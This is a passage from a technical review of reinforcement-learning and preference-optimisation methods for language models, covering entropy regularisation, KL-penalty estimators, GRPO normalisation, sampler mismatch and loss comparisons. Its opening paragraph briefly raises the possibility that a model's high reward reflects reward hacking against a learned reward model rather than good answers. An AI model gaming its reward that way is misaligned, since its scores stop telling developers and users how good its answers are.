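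TRE's largest gain was on a chat task with a learned reward model, where it raised the smaller model's average reward from 3.24 to 3.88. The reward model's scores ranged from −3.5 to 4.0, so this average was close to the maximum. The high average could reflect excellent answers or over-optimisation against the reward model. Huang and colleagues treated the reward as the true goal and did not test for reward hacking.

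### Entropy floors and random seeds

Another approach sets a minimum level of entropy instead of rewarding more of it. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ERA. The model generates responses as usual, but if a successful response has too little entropy at its most uncertain positions, ERA computes the update as though the model's distribution had been sharper.

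Sharpening keeps the distribution from narrowing because the update is computed as if likely tokens were already well learned. It therefore raises their scores less and the scores of unlikely tokens more. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An ordinary update raises the first token's score by 0.2 when it appears in a successful response, and the second's by 0.8. With ERA's usual setting, the sharpened probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06, so the increases become 0.06 and 0.94.

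Kang and colleagues prove that ERA maintains a minimum entropy under certain assumptions. ERA adds no entropy term to the objective, but its update is no longer the gradient of expected reward. On six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.2% with ERA and 45.7% with GRPO alone. This comparison did not include an ordinary entropy bonus.

Hu and colleagues try to create variety between whole responses instead of individual tokens. Info-GRPO, their method, adds a random seed number to the prompt for half of the responses. It rewards entropy when there is no seed and penalises it when there is one, so that each seed should lead to its own confident line of reasoning. Average accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 49.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 41.2% to 41.4% for the general Qwen2.5-7B.

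The reward for entropy has half the weight of the penalty. If the model ignored the seed, the rewarded and penalised entropies would be equal, so the objective would penalise entropy overall. Hu and colleagues found that outputs correlated with their seeds. But their main comparison does not separate the benefit of this correlation from that of a simple entropy penalty, which also stabilised the smallest Pythia model.

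### Tasks that need precise actions

Entropy can also mislead training in settings without a huge vocabulary. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studies control tasks in which an agent chooses numbers, such as motor speeds. In its simplest example, the agent first picks a good or a bad branch and then an action between −1 and 1. On the good branch, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. On the bad branch, every action earns −1.

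The good branch is better for an agent that can act precisely, but acting precisely lowers entropy, which for a uniform choice over an interval is the logarithm of its width. With α = 1, the good branch is worth about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.6, while the bad branch is worth about −1 + log 2 = −0.3. The maximum-entropy policy therefore takes the bad branch almost 60% of the time, even with unlimited training. The good branch is worth more only when α is below about 0.86.

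Zhang and colleagues prove that extra states of this kind can make the maximum-entropy policy do anything at a chosen point in a task without changing the highest-reward policy. The gap between the two policies can therefore be arbitrarily large, but the theorem does not show how often such states occur.

In a comparison on realistic tasks, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At critical moments, SAC overvalued actions that led to states where many actions were about equally poor.

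SAC and PPO differ in more than their use of entropy, so the comparison alone does not identify the cause. In a further experiment, the researchers changed only SAC. They trained a second network to estimate future reward without the entropy bonus, and used its estimates wherever they differed greatly from the original network's. SAC then improved on both the vehicle and the quadrotor.

The same distortion helped on other tasks. In one, an agent had to reach a goal behind a wall. PPO converged to a poor solution in front of the wall, while SAC kept exploring and found a way around it. SAC also did better at making a one-legged robot hop, because the entropy bonus led the robot to try a risky forward lean that at first earned less reward than standing steadily.

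## Gradients that do not match the stated objective

Training updates a model by following a gradient, so a well-chosen objective helps only if the code computes that objective's gradient. The KL penalty is the clearest example of how reinforcement learning code can estimate a quantity correctly but differentiate it incorrectly, without raising an error.

### Three estimates of the KL penalty

The penalty KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is an average over all possible responses, so programs estimate it from samples. Write u for π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x). Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, list three widely used estimators, which John Schulman described in 2020:

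k1 = −log u,  k2 = ½(log u)²,  k3 = u − 1 − log u.

If the responses come from π_θ, the average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, and the average of k3 is the same because u averages to 1. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples.

In the toy case, the optimal policy for β = 1 has a divergence of 0.323 from the reference. k1 is −1.027 for the brush-off (A), −0.027 for the half explanation (B) and 0.973 for the good explanation (C). The corresponding values of k3 are 0.766, 0.000 and 0.351. Under the policy, k1 and k3 both average 0.323, while k2 averages 0.345, which is slightly too high.

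### Why a correct value can have a wrong gradient

Changing the policy changes the average of an estimate k in two ways. It changes k for each response, and it changes how often each response occurs. By the product rule,

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π_θ(y|x)].

Programs usually compute only one of these terms. A program that adds βk to the loss and differentiates it gets the first term. One that subtracts βk from the reward and treats it as a constant gets the second.

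For k1, the first term is always zero. The reference policy is fixed, so

E[∇k1] = E[∇log π_θ] = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) ∇π_θ(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)
= Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

Placing k1 in the loss therefore adds noise without applying any penalty on average. The gradient is complete when k1 is in the reward, because the missing term is zero.

k2 gives the least accurate estimate of the value, but it has the right gradient when placed in the loss. Its derivative is log(π_θ/π_ref) ∇log π_θ, the same term k1 contributes when placed in the reward.

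With k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, the average gradient is −E[u ∇log π_θ], where u = π_ref/π_θ. Weighting by u turns an average over the policy into one over the reference, so the average gradient equals −E_ref[∇log π_θ], which is the gradient of the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

The reversed penalty strongly discourages the policy from dropping behaviour the reference policy would produce, but only weakly discourages new behaviour. For the strange token in the earlier example, the usual KL penalty subtracts 9.2β from the reward. With k3 in the loss, the weight pushing the token's probability down is β(1 − u), which never exceeds β.

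The two penalties also have different optima. In the toy case with β = 0.1, the optimal policy returns the brush-off about five times in a billion under the usual penalty and 2.5% of the time under the reversed one.

Placing k3 in the reward is worse because the penalty's average gradient is then the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) minus that of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), and the subtracted term pushes the policy away from the reference. If a response is ten times less likely under the policy than under the reference, k3 is 6.7, and subtracting this from the reward makes the response even less likely.

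| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient | Zero on average, plus noise |
| k2 | Biased | Correct gradient, for whole responses |
| k3 | Correct gradient plus a push away from the reference | Gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) |

The "whole responses" condition matters because programs often apply these formulas to each token. An early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore their penalties. Suppose the policy chooses an opening token as often as the reference does, but the log-ratios of the tokens after it add up to 2. The correct gradient gives the opening token a weight of 2β, but token-by-token k2 in the loss gives it no weight. Yao and colleagues show that token-by-token k3 in the loss also omits these future penalties.

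### Experiments with the estimators

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at some settings, and its stable runs did about as well as training with no penalty, as the proof predicts. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

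Training remained stable with GRPO's choice, k3 in the loss, despite its biased gradient, probably because it is still the gradient of a sensible penalty. However, k1 in the reward gave better final models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6.2% higher in relative terms on two maths tests and 19.1% higher on three university science tests. Llama's were 15.9% higher on maths and 3.7% higher on science.

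These gains may not come entirely from the correct gradient. Lowering β improved results with both methods, and the same β need not produce an equally strong penalty in both. The Qwen models trained with k3 stayed closer to the reference, as measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), so their penalty may have been more restrictive. Shah and colleagues say their measurements do not explain the difference in performance.

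A further test supports the mathematics more directly. Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, and at β = 0.1, Qwen did better with k3 in both places than with k3 in the loss alone. But computing a penalty's gradient correctly helps only if the penalty itself is useful. When the team trained a smaller model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the model did best with no KL penalty.

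Evidence on k2 comes from *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025), which trained a diffusion language model to solve Sudoku puzzles. This kind of model fills in masked words in any order. Training with k2 in the loss was stable and reached the highest reward, while training with k1 collapsed and training with k3 barely improved. The paper computed k3 on whole responses, where u can become enormous, so the k3 result does not contradict the stability of token-by-token k3 in ordinary models.

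### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient, but dividing by the standard deviation can change the objective.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy solves a problem with probability p. The standard deviation is then √(p(1−p)), and for a large group the expected gradient is

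∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇[2 arcsin √p].

GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate on a problem, instead of the average pass rate. A small gain in pass rate has a weight of 3.3 at p = 0.1, 2 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at p = 0.9, so dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards favours nearly solved problems as much as hard ones. A policy that solved every problem would maximise both averages, so the weights matter when limited network capacity or a limited number of updates prevents the policy from doing so.

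The effect is weaker in practice because groups are small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact update when k of G responses are correct. It is the average of ∇log π_θ over correct responses minus the average over incorrect ones, with the difference multiplied by √(k(G−k))/G. If all the responses are correct or all are wrong, the update is zero. With eight responses per group, the expected weights are about 2.3 at p = 0.1 and 1.9 at p = 0.5, much closer together than the large-group values of 3.3 and 2.

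On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured pass rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight responses would produce no update. They also estimate that, in the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the gradient from problems with extreme pass rates from 13.9% to 24.7%. The GRPO variant Dr. GRPO omits this division, and another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose standard deviation is zero.

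### Over-confident predictions

The division does more harm when outcomes are random. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward favours honest predictions.

Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% prediction earns 0.118 more reward. If it doesn't, the 80% prediction earns 0.693 more. On average, the 80% prediction, which is correct, earns 0.044 more. But in a group of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation always gives the prediction with the higher reward a score of +1 and the other −1. The 90% prediction gets +1 four times out of five, so its average score is +0.6 and GRPO trains the model to be over-confident.

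In a synthetic test with 20 categories of questions, GRPO converged to the most extreme predictions available. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. When Qwen3-4B was trained to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

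The rewards in these experiments were not 0 or 1, so the arcsine formula does not apply. The experiments show a separate effect of the same division.

### The case for keeping the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, as a way to adapt the step size to each problem. A large step is risky where the slope of the objective changes quickly. In a simplified model with one correct answer per problem, they prove that the slope's rate of change is at most a constant times p(1−p). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the steps larger on problems where the slope is known to change slowly.

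They prove a better convergence bound for GRPO than for training without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, if that standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over problems and updates. The proof also assumes that gradients from different problems do not interfere. In their experiments, this assumption nearly held at the start of training but not by the end.

After 300 updates, the division had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training accuracy on school maths by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. This advantage then shrank. The division made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems.

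This is a good argument for dividing when answers are definitely right or wrong and the aim is to solve as many problems as possible quickly. It does not apply to the calibration tasks, where the division changes which prediction training converges to.

### Penalties and lengths inside the group

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also complicates the advice to put k1 in the reward. Suppose both responses in a group are correct, but their log-ratios are 2 and 4. With β = 0.001, their penalised rewards are 0.998 and 0.996, which the division turns into +1 and −1. If β were ten times smaller, the result would be the same, apart from the effect of the small constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. So a KL penalty that should have only a tiny effect produces a full-sized update.

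Yao and colleagues therefore normalise the original rewards first and then, for each token, subtract the k1 penalties for that token and all later ones. They report that applying the penalty before normalisation led to collapse. Shah and colleagues succeeded with k1 in the reward, but their methods did not divide by the standard deviation, so the two results do not conflict.

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each response. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token wrong answer, which weakens the penalty for long wrong answers. The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, cited by Bereket and Leskovec, found that this averaging biases models towards longer outputs.

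### When another policy writes the responses

These gradient formulas assume that the current policy generated the responses. Large training systems often break this assumption even when developers intend to train on-policy, because they use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can also change which part of the network processes a token.

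Many systems also save time by letting the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer updates the model. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates the mismatch this causes from numerical mismatch with one extra calculation, in which the trainer computes each token's probability using the sampler's weights. The difference between this probability and the sampler's own is numerical, and the difference between it and the probability under the trainer's current weights is due to stale weights.

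If q is the sampler's distribution, the average of ∇log π_θ over tokens sampled from q is −∇KL(q ‖ π_θ), which is zero only when q matches π_θ. After a mistake in a solution, for example, most continuations score below the group's average, so training pushes the policy away from q at that point, even if no continuation is worse than the others.

### How much damage the mismatch does

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the numerical mismatch by comparing vLLM, a standard sampler, with VeXact, a sampling program that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but on some tokens it was close to 1, which means the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

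With vLLM as the sampler, the training reward of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, whereas with *VeXact* it reached 0.753. Only the sampler differed, which is strong evidence that numerical mismatch alone can cause collapse.

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch, weighting each token by its current probability divided by its probability when sampled. The trainer can recompute the old probability or use the one the sampler recorded. Recomputing it eventually reduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reward to almost zero, and using the recorded one reduced the reward to about 0.4. *VeXact* kept it around 0.93. Recomputation also hides the problem, because it compares the trainer with itself. The k1 and k3 estimates of KL divergence stayed nearly flat while the reward was already falling.

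### Importance weights and their limits

The textbook correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution by its probability under the trainer divided by its probability under the sampler. This corrects for the mismatch in choosing each token, but not for the mismatch in generating the text before it. Correcting for the whole response requires multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, which can give a few responses enormous weights. Even single-token ratios can be very large, so most methods cap or discard the large ones.

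A fixed cap on the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch by the odds, p/(1−p), that each program assigns to a token. If the trainer's probability is 0.5 and the sampler's odds are a tenth of the trainer's, the ratio is 5.5. If the trainer's probability is 0.99, the same tenfold difference in odds gives a ratio of only 1.09. The paper's method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), lowers the cap as the trainer's confidence rises.

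The table shows how accurately three mixture-of-experts models, trained on school maths problems, performed on five maths benchmarks, averaged over three runs. IcePop ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range.

| Model | No correction | Exact ratio | Cap of 2 | IcePop | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0% | 32.5% | 31.4% | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 37.2% |
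| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3% | 68.7% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

CIS had the highest average for every model, but it beat IcePop by less than a point each time, which is similar to the variation between runs. How a cap is designed can matter more than the choice between these two methods. On the first model, a fixed cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as CIS but cut average accuracy to 8.9%.

Corrections that work at first can fail during longer training. In *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained without correction collapsed after about 300 steps. Capping each token's ratio was the only form of importance weighting that prevented the collapse, though most others delayed it. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth also kept the mismatch small. The paper then proposes a schedule that starts at the full rate and reduces it after responses suddenly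 grow longer. This schedule stabilised models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mismatch grows with the training dynamics, but Li and colleagues found that its numerical part stayed almost constant. Li and colleagues' runs lasted only 40 steps, so their result does not rule out growth later in training.

### Stale weights and the effective sample size

Li and colleagues tested whether numerical errors and stale weights need different corrections. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, the arithmetic task from the entropy experiments. One sampler used low-precision numbers, and another kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. Score centring subtracts the sampler's average of ∇log π_θ at each position, which removes the unwanted push away from or towards the sampler. The table shows test accuracy at the end of training. For comparison, accuracy was 8.2%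 before training and 46.5% after true on-policy training.

| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centring was enough for the low-precision sampler, whose errors stayed nearly the same size. With stale weights, each biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. Importance weights can interrupt this feedback loop, but only while the ratios stay fairly even.

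The effective sample size measures how even the importance ratios are across tokens. Each ratio ρ is the probability the trainer gives a token with its current weights, divided by the probability it gives that token with the sampler's weights. As a share of the batch, the effective sample size is 1/E[ρ²]. This share is 1 when every ratio is 1, but falls to about 0.5 when 99% of tokens have a ratio of 0.9 and the other 1% have a ratio of 10.9.

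On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, when the model trained with importance weights also began to differ from on-policy models by more than those models differed from one another. By step 30, the difference was 152 times the normal variation among on-policy models. Its final accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 33.4% before training and 57.6% with on-policy training.

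The team's discrepancy-lag correction (DLC) combines centring with limits on the ratios and copies the new weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. It reached 51.9% with only one copy per run. Ordinary importance weighting with the same copying rule averaged 36.6%, because one of its three runs collapsed. On the smaller model, however, DLC was no more accurate than importance weights with centring, and the researchers did not test that combination on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

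A warning level of one half is therefore useful in this experiment, but there is little reason to treat it as a universal limit, because the tests used short responses, one simple task and a sampler that would otherwise never have received new weights. Developers can also use a loss designed for older samples, such as the mean-reward regression described earlier.

When the team removed the copying rule from DLC, two of the three runs on the larger model fell below their starting accuracy. The usual measurement of divergence, on text from the initial model, showed nothing abnormal. The failures appeared only in the trained model's own responses, where about 90% of the divergence came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001.

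## Whether repaired losses train better models

Most of the repairs described so far beat DPO in tests by the researchers who proposed them, but these tests are often small. Cho and colleagues, for example, say that a shortage of GPUs kept them from testing bounded DPO on more models and against more algorithms. Even when a new loss does better, the repaired assumption may not be the reason. The loss may behave like DPO with a better β or learning rate, or it may produce longer or tidier answers that the benchmark rewards.

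### Eight losses on one grid

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models with eight losses, using the same preference pairs and the same fine-tuned starting models. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss, then compared the losses at their best settings. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. ORPO scores a response by its odds, π/(1−π), and has no reference policy. Cal-DPO, NCA, APO-Zero and ASFT are pointwise losses, which also push each response's score up or down independently of the other's.

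Tuning left little difference between the losses on summaries of Reddit posts. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat the reference summaries between 90.2% and 92.6% of the time when trained with seven of the losses, and 87.2% of the time when trained with ASFT. With 500 test summaries, the sampling error on each figure is about 1.3 points.

On chat tasks, the pairwise losses did better than the pointwise losses in larger models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard when trained with pairwise losses and 13.5% to 17.3% with pointwise losses. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, this one gave the largest gap (p = 0.014). The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B, but results with the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

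To counter likelihood displacement, Cal-DPO adds a target that should stop the preferred response from losing probability, but it scored 15.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 19.0% for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. Cal-DPO's lower score is also consistent with the earlier evidence that displacement is often harmless in general chat training. It can't be used to predict results in refusal training, where displacement did serious damage.

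Pairwise losses can perform differently. On Arena-Hard with Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% and IPO 15.9%, a gap well outside the confidence intervals. But a missing hyperparameter could matter far more than the choice of loss. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, about eight times the gap between the best and worst of the eight tuned losses.

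ORPO's results also depended on the training pipeline. ORPO is meant to replace the separate fine-tuning stage, so its loss includes a supervised term. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 14.8%. When ORPO was instead applied after a separate fine-tuning stage, without the supervised term, the win rate was 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

### Broader comparisons

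*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Reddit summaries and helpful or harmless dialogue. Each algorithm had the same compute budget and three values to try for each of three hyperparameters. The best results came from IPO, DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient method) and best-of-N cloning, which trains a model to imitate the best of several samples. PPO was not in the leading group. The study ran DPO online, so its ranking is weak evidence about losses for fixed datasets.

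The study can separate strong methods from weak ones, but it can't rank the strong ones. The win rates come from 200 prompts and a judge model that is right about 70% of the time. If the judge's errors favour neither side, a true difference of 10 points shows up as 4, close to the sampling error of 3.5 points. The best learning rate was often the lowest one tried, so some algorithms might do better at a lower one.

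*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and five runs per loss. DPO averaged 49.8%. No alternative was significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that the choice of loss has a negligible effect.

That conclusion is too strong. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points and DPO-Positive beat it by 3.9. Gains of that size would be useful, but five noisy runs could not meet the strict significance threshold. Both loss functions directly support the probability of the preferred response. In a related comparison, supervised training on correct solutions beat DPO by 5.3 points, so imitation may explain the lead of ORPO and DPO-Positive. Li also reports that for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with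 the same training loss because of a data-shuffling bug, so those runs may not have been independent.

Li tested each loss at a single setting instead of tuning it, which was especially unfair to SimPO. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the preferred response meets SimPO's margin only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the other's, which makes its tokens about 148 times as likely on average. At β = 2 and the same margin, the factor is 1.28. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched for SimPO's β between 2.0 and 2.5, in line with earlier work, so Li's result shows that SimPO fails at an unsuitable setting.

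In an older test that did tune each loss separately, *PORT* (2024) reports 58.9% on GSM8K for DPO and between 54.6% and 56.4% for IPO, KTO and ORPO.

### How much the baseline's settings matter

Comparing a repaired loss with carelessly tuned DPO can show an apparent gain larger than most repairs produce. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of β and learning rate. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole gain over the fine-tuned starting model was only 176 points. They ran each combination only once, so chance accounts for some of the spread.

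Borrowing settings from another experiment is risky. Mahadik and colleagues took the combination of settings that worked best on one preference dataset and tried it on UltraFeedback, where it was the worst of the nine combinations tested for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. A researcher who tunes a new loss on UltraFeedback but copies DPO's settings from elsewhere could therefore report a large gain over a poorly tuned baseline.

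Validation loss is also an unreliable guide to good settings. Its rank correlation with benchmark results was between 0.10 and 0.18. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) explains part of the problem. The DPO loss depends only on βh, where h is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. A policy with h = 10 and β = 0.1 therefore has the same loss, 0.313, as one with h = 100 and β = 0.01.

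Kruzhilov also shows that changing β changes the size of each update. The gradient with respect to h is −βσ(−βh), which starts at −β/2. Suppose training effectively stops on a pair once the size of this gradient falls below a tolerance τ. The final gap is then

h = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1),

provided β is greater than 2τ. Below that, the policy hardly moves at all. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ, and it shrinks again as β increases.

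In Kruzhilov's experiments, which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent, the KL divergence per token rose from 0.54 at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but the policy barely moved at β = 0.0005. The last result contradicts the usual rule that a smaller β lets the policy move further. The effect is weaker in ordinary training because most developers use adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which partly compensate for the small gradients that a small β produces. Even so, a new loss that rescales DPO's gradient may outperform DPO only because it has a better step size.

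### When the benchmark rewards format

Li's larger models show how scoring rules can create a difference between methods. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% on GSM8K and supervised fine-tuning scored 76.4% under a strict rule that accepts an answer only in the required format. Under a flexible rule that looks for the number anywhere in the response, SimPO scored about 80.9% and supervised fine-tuning about 80.3%. The lead shrank from 9.4 points to 0.6, so nearly all of SimPO's advantage was in formatting.

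Which settings look best can also depend on the benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Mahadik and colleagues got the best chat results with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the best results on fixed-answer tests with 2 × 10⁻⁶. Researchers who tune on chat and report only chat results may therefore miss a loss of other abilities.

### Ablations that separate the explanations

Researchers can rule out a hyperparameter effect by tuning both β and the learning rate for DPO as thoroughly as for the new loss. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a loss that weights tokens differently, tried seven values of β for each loss, from 0.2 down to 0.002. DPO did best at about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that, while the new loss kept improving and at 0.002 beat DPO's best result. A poor choice of β for DPO cannot explain that advantage. But both losses used the same learning rate, and DPO might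 tolerate a smaller β at a lower learning rate. *Pre-DPO* searched over both hyperparameters, but it chose β at one learning rate before trying others, which can miss the best combination.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a regularising term to length-normalised DPO and compares versions with and without it. The term raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates in all three models tested, by 0.5 to 1.6 points before adjusting for answer length and by 0.7 to 1.9 points after, so longer answers don't explain the gain. On the older AlpacaEval 1, however, the full method beat ordinary DPO in only one of the three models.

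*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a loss called RMiPO and compares it with other losses, with no length normalisation in any of them. On Mistral 7B, the length-adjusted win rate was 33.7% for RMiPO, 30.5% for SimPO and 20.3% for DPO. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 44.4%, 42.4% and 40.2% in the same order, and AlphaDPO tied with RMiPO. RMiPO's lead over DPO therefore does not come from length normalisation, but the comparison does not show which other part of the loss produces it.

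Few papers test whether repairing the assumption caused the gain. If it did, the gain should shrink on data where the assumption already holds, and a simpler fix for the same violation should recover most of it. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler fix in constrained preference optimisation, and it fell well short of the full method, which counts against their explanation. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test, in which random numbers worked as well as FlowRL's learned normaliser.

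### Losses that move between tasks

A repaired loss can work as intended and still leave a model worse at some tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a small part of Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about financial filings, using a length-normalised DPO loss with an added supervised term. The added term should keep the preferred responses from losing probability. Most pairs favoured long analytical answers, and the rest favoured the correct choice of tool. The table shows accuracy on three tasks before and after training, averaged over eight runs.

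| Task | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a company, section and date | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.5 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 |

The implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed close to zero, as the supervised term should ensure, and at least 96% of the growth in the reward gap came from lower rewards for the rejected responses. Keeping the probabilities of the preferred responses stable therefore didn't protect performance on other tasks. The preference data contained neither sorting nor extraction queries, so missing coverage alone doesn't explain the difference between the two tasks. In sorting, the model often chose the wrong category and sometimes invented a new one.

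Strict scoring would also have misled Yuan about extraction. Partway through training, accuracy appeared to fall to 61.6%, but it was 98.8% when the scorer treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

The study has no runs without the supervised term or with a different loss, so it can't show which part of the training caused the damage. More than a quarter of the decline in sorting had occurred by step 20 of 180, possibly because the learning rate started at its full value. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* directly compares DPO with and without the supervised term, though on only one benchmark. Adding the term raised the AlpacaEval 1 win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 91.7% to 93.5%, but lowered Mistral 7B's from 94.7% to 92.2% and OLMo 7B's from 79.6% to 66.5%.

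### What open recipes use

Developers who publish their full training recipes have mostly kept DPO and made small changes to it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, uses DPO with each log-ratio divided by the length of its response, a loss taken from an earlier open recipe, Tülu 3. The team tuned the learning rate and the amount of preference data for each model but kept β at 5. They found that training improved performance up to a point, which varied by task, and then made it worse.

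Dividing by length makes a β of 5 act like ordinary DPO's usual β of 0.1 for a 50-token response and like 0.01 for a 500-token one. Mahadik and colleagues, who used preference data released with Olmo 3, also got their best overall results with ordinary DPO at a β of 0.01, the lowest value they tried. The division does not follow from the DPO derivation because, as with SimPO, a penalty that varies with length leaves an extra term that the loss ignores.

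*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also follows the Tülu 3 recommendation, using β = 5 for seven of its eight models and 0.5 for the smallest. It wrongly describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalised, when the original loss sums the log-ratios of all the tokens. In both cases the choice of loss is based on precedent and practical results, not a derivation.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) ends its recipe with reinforcement learning instead. The policy writes new responses, and training maximises a reward model's raw score with a penalty for excessive length. The developers tested prompts from HelpSteer3, which were more varied than those from HH-RLHF, but the reward rose slowly and the model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions, so they used the HH-RLHF prompts.

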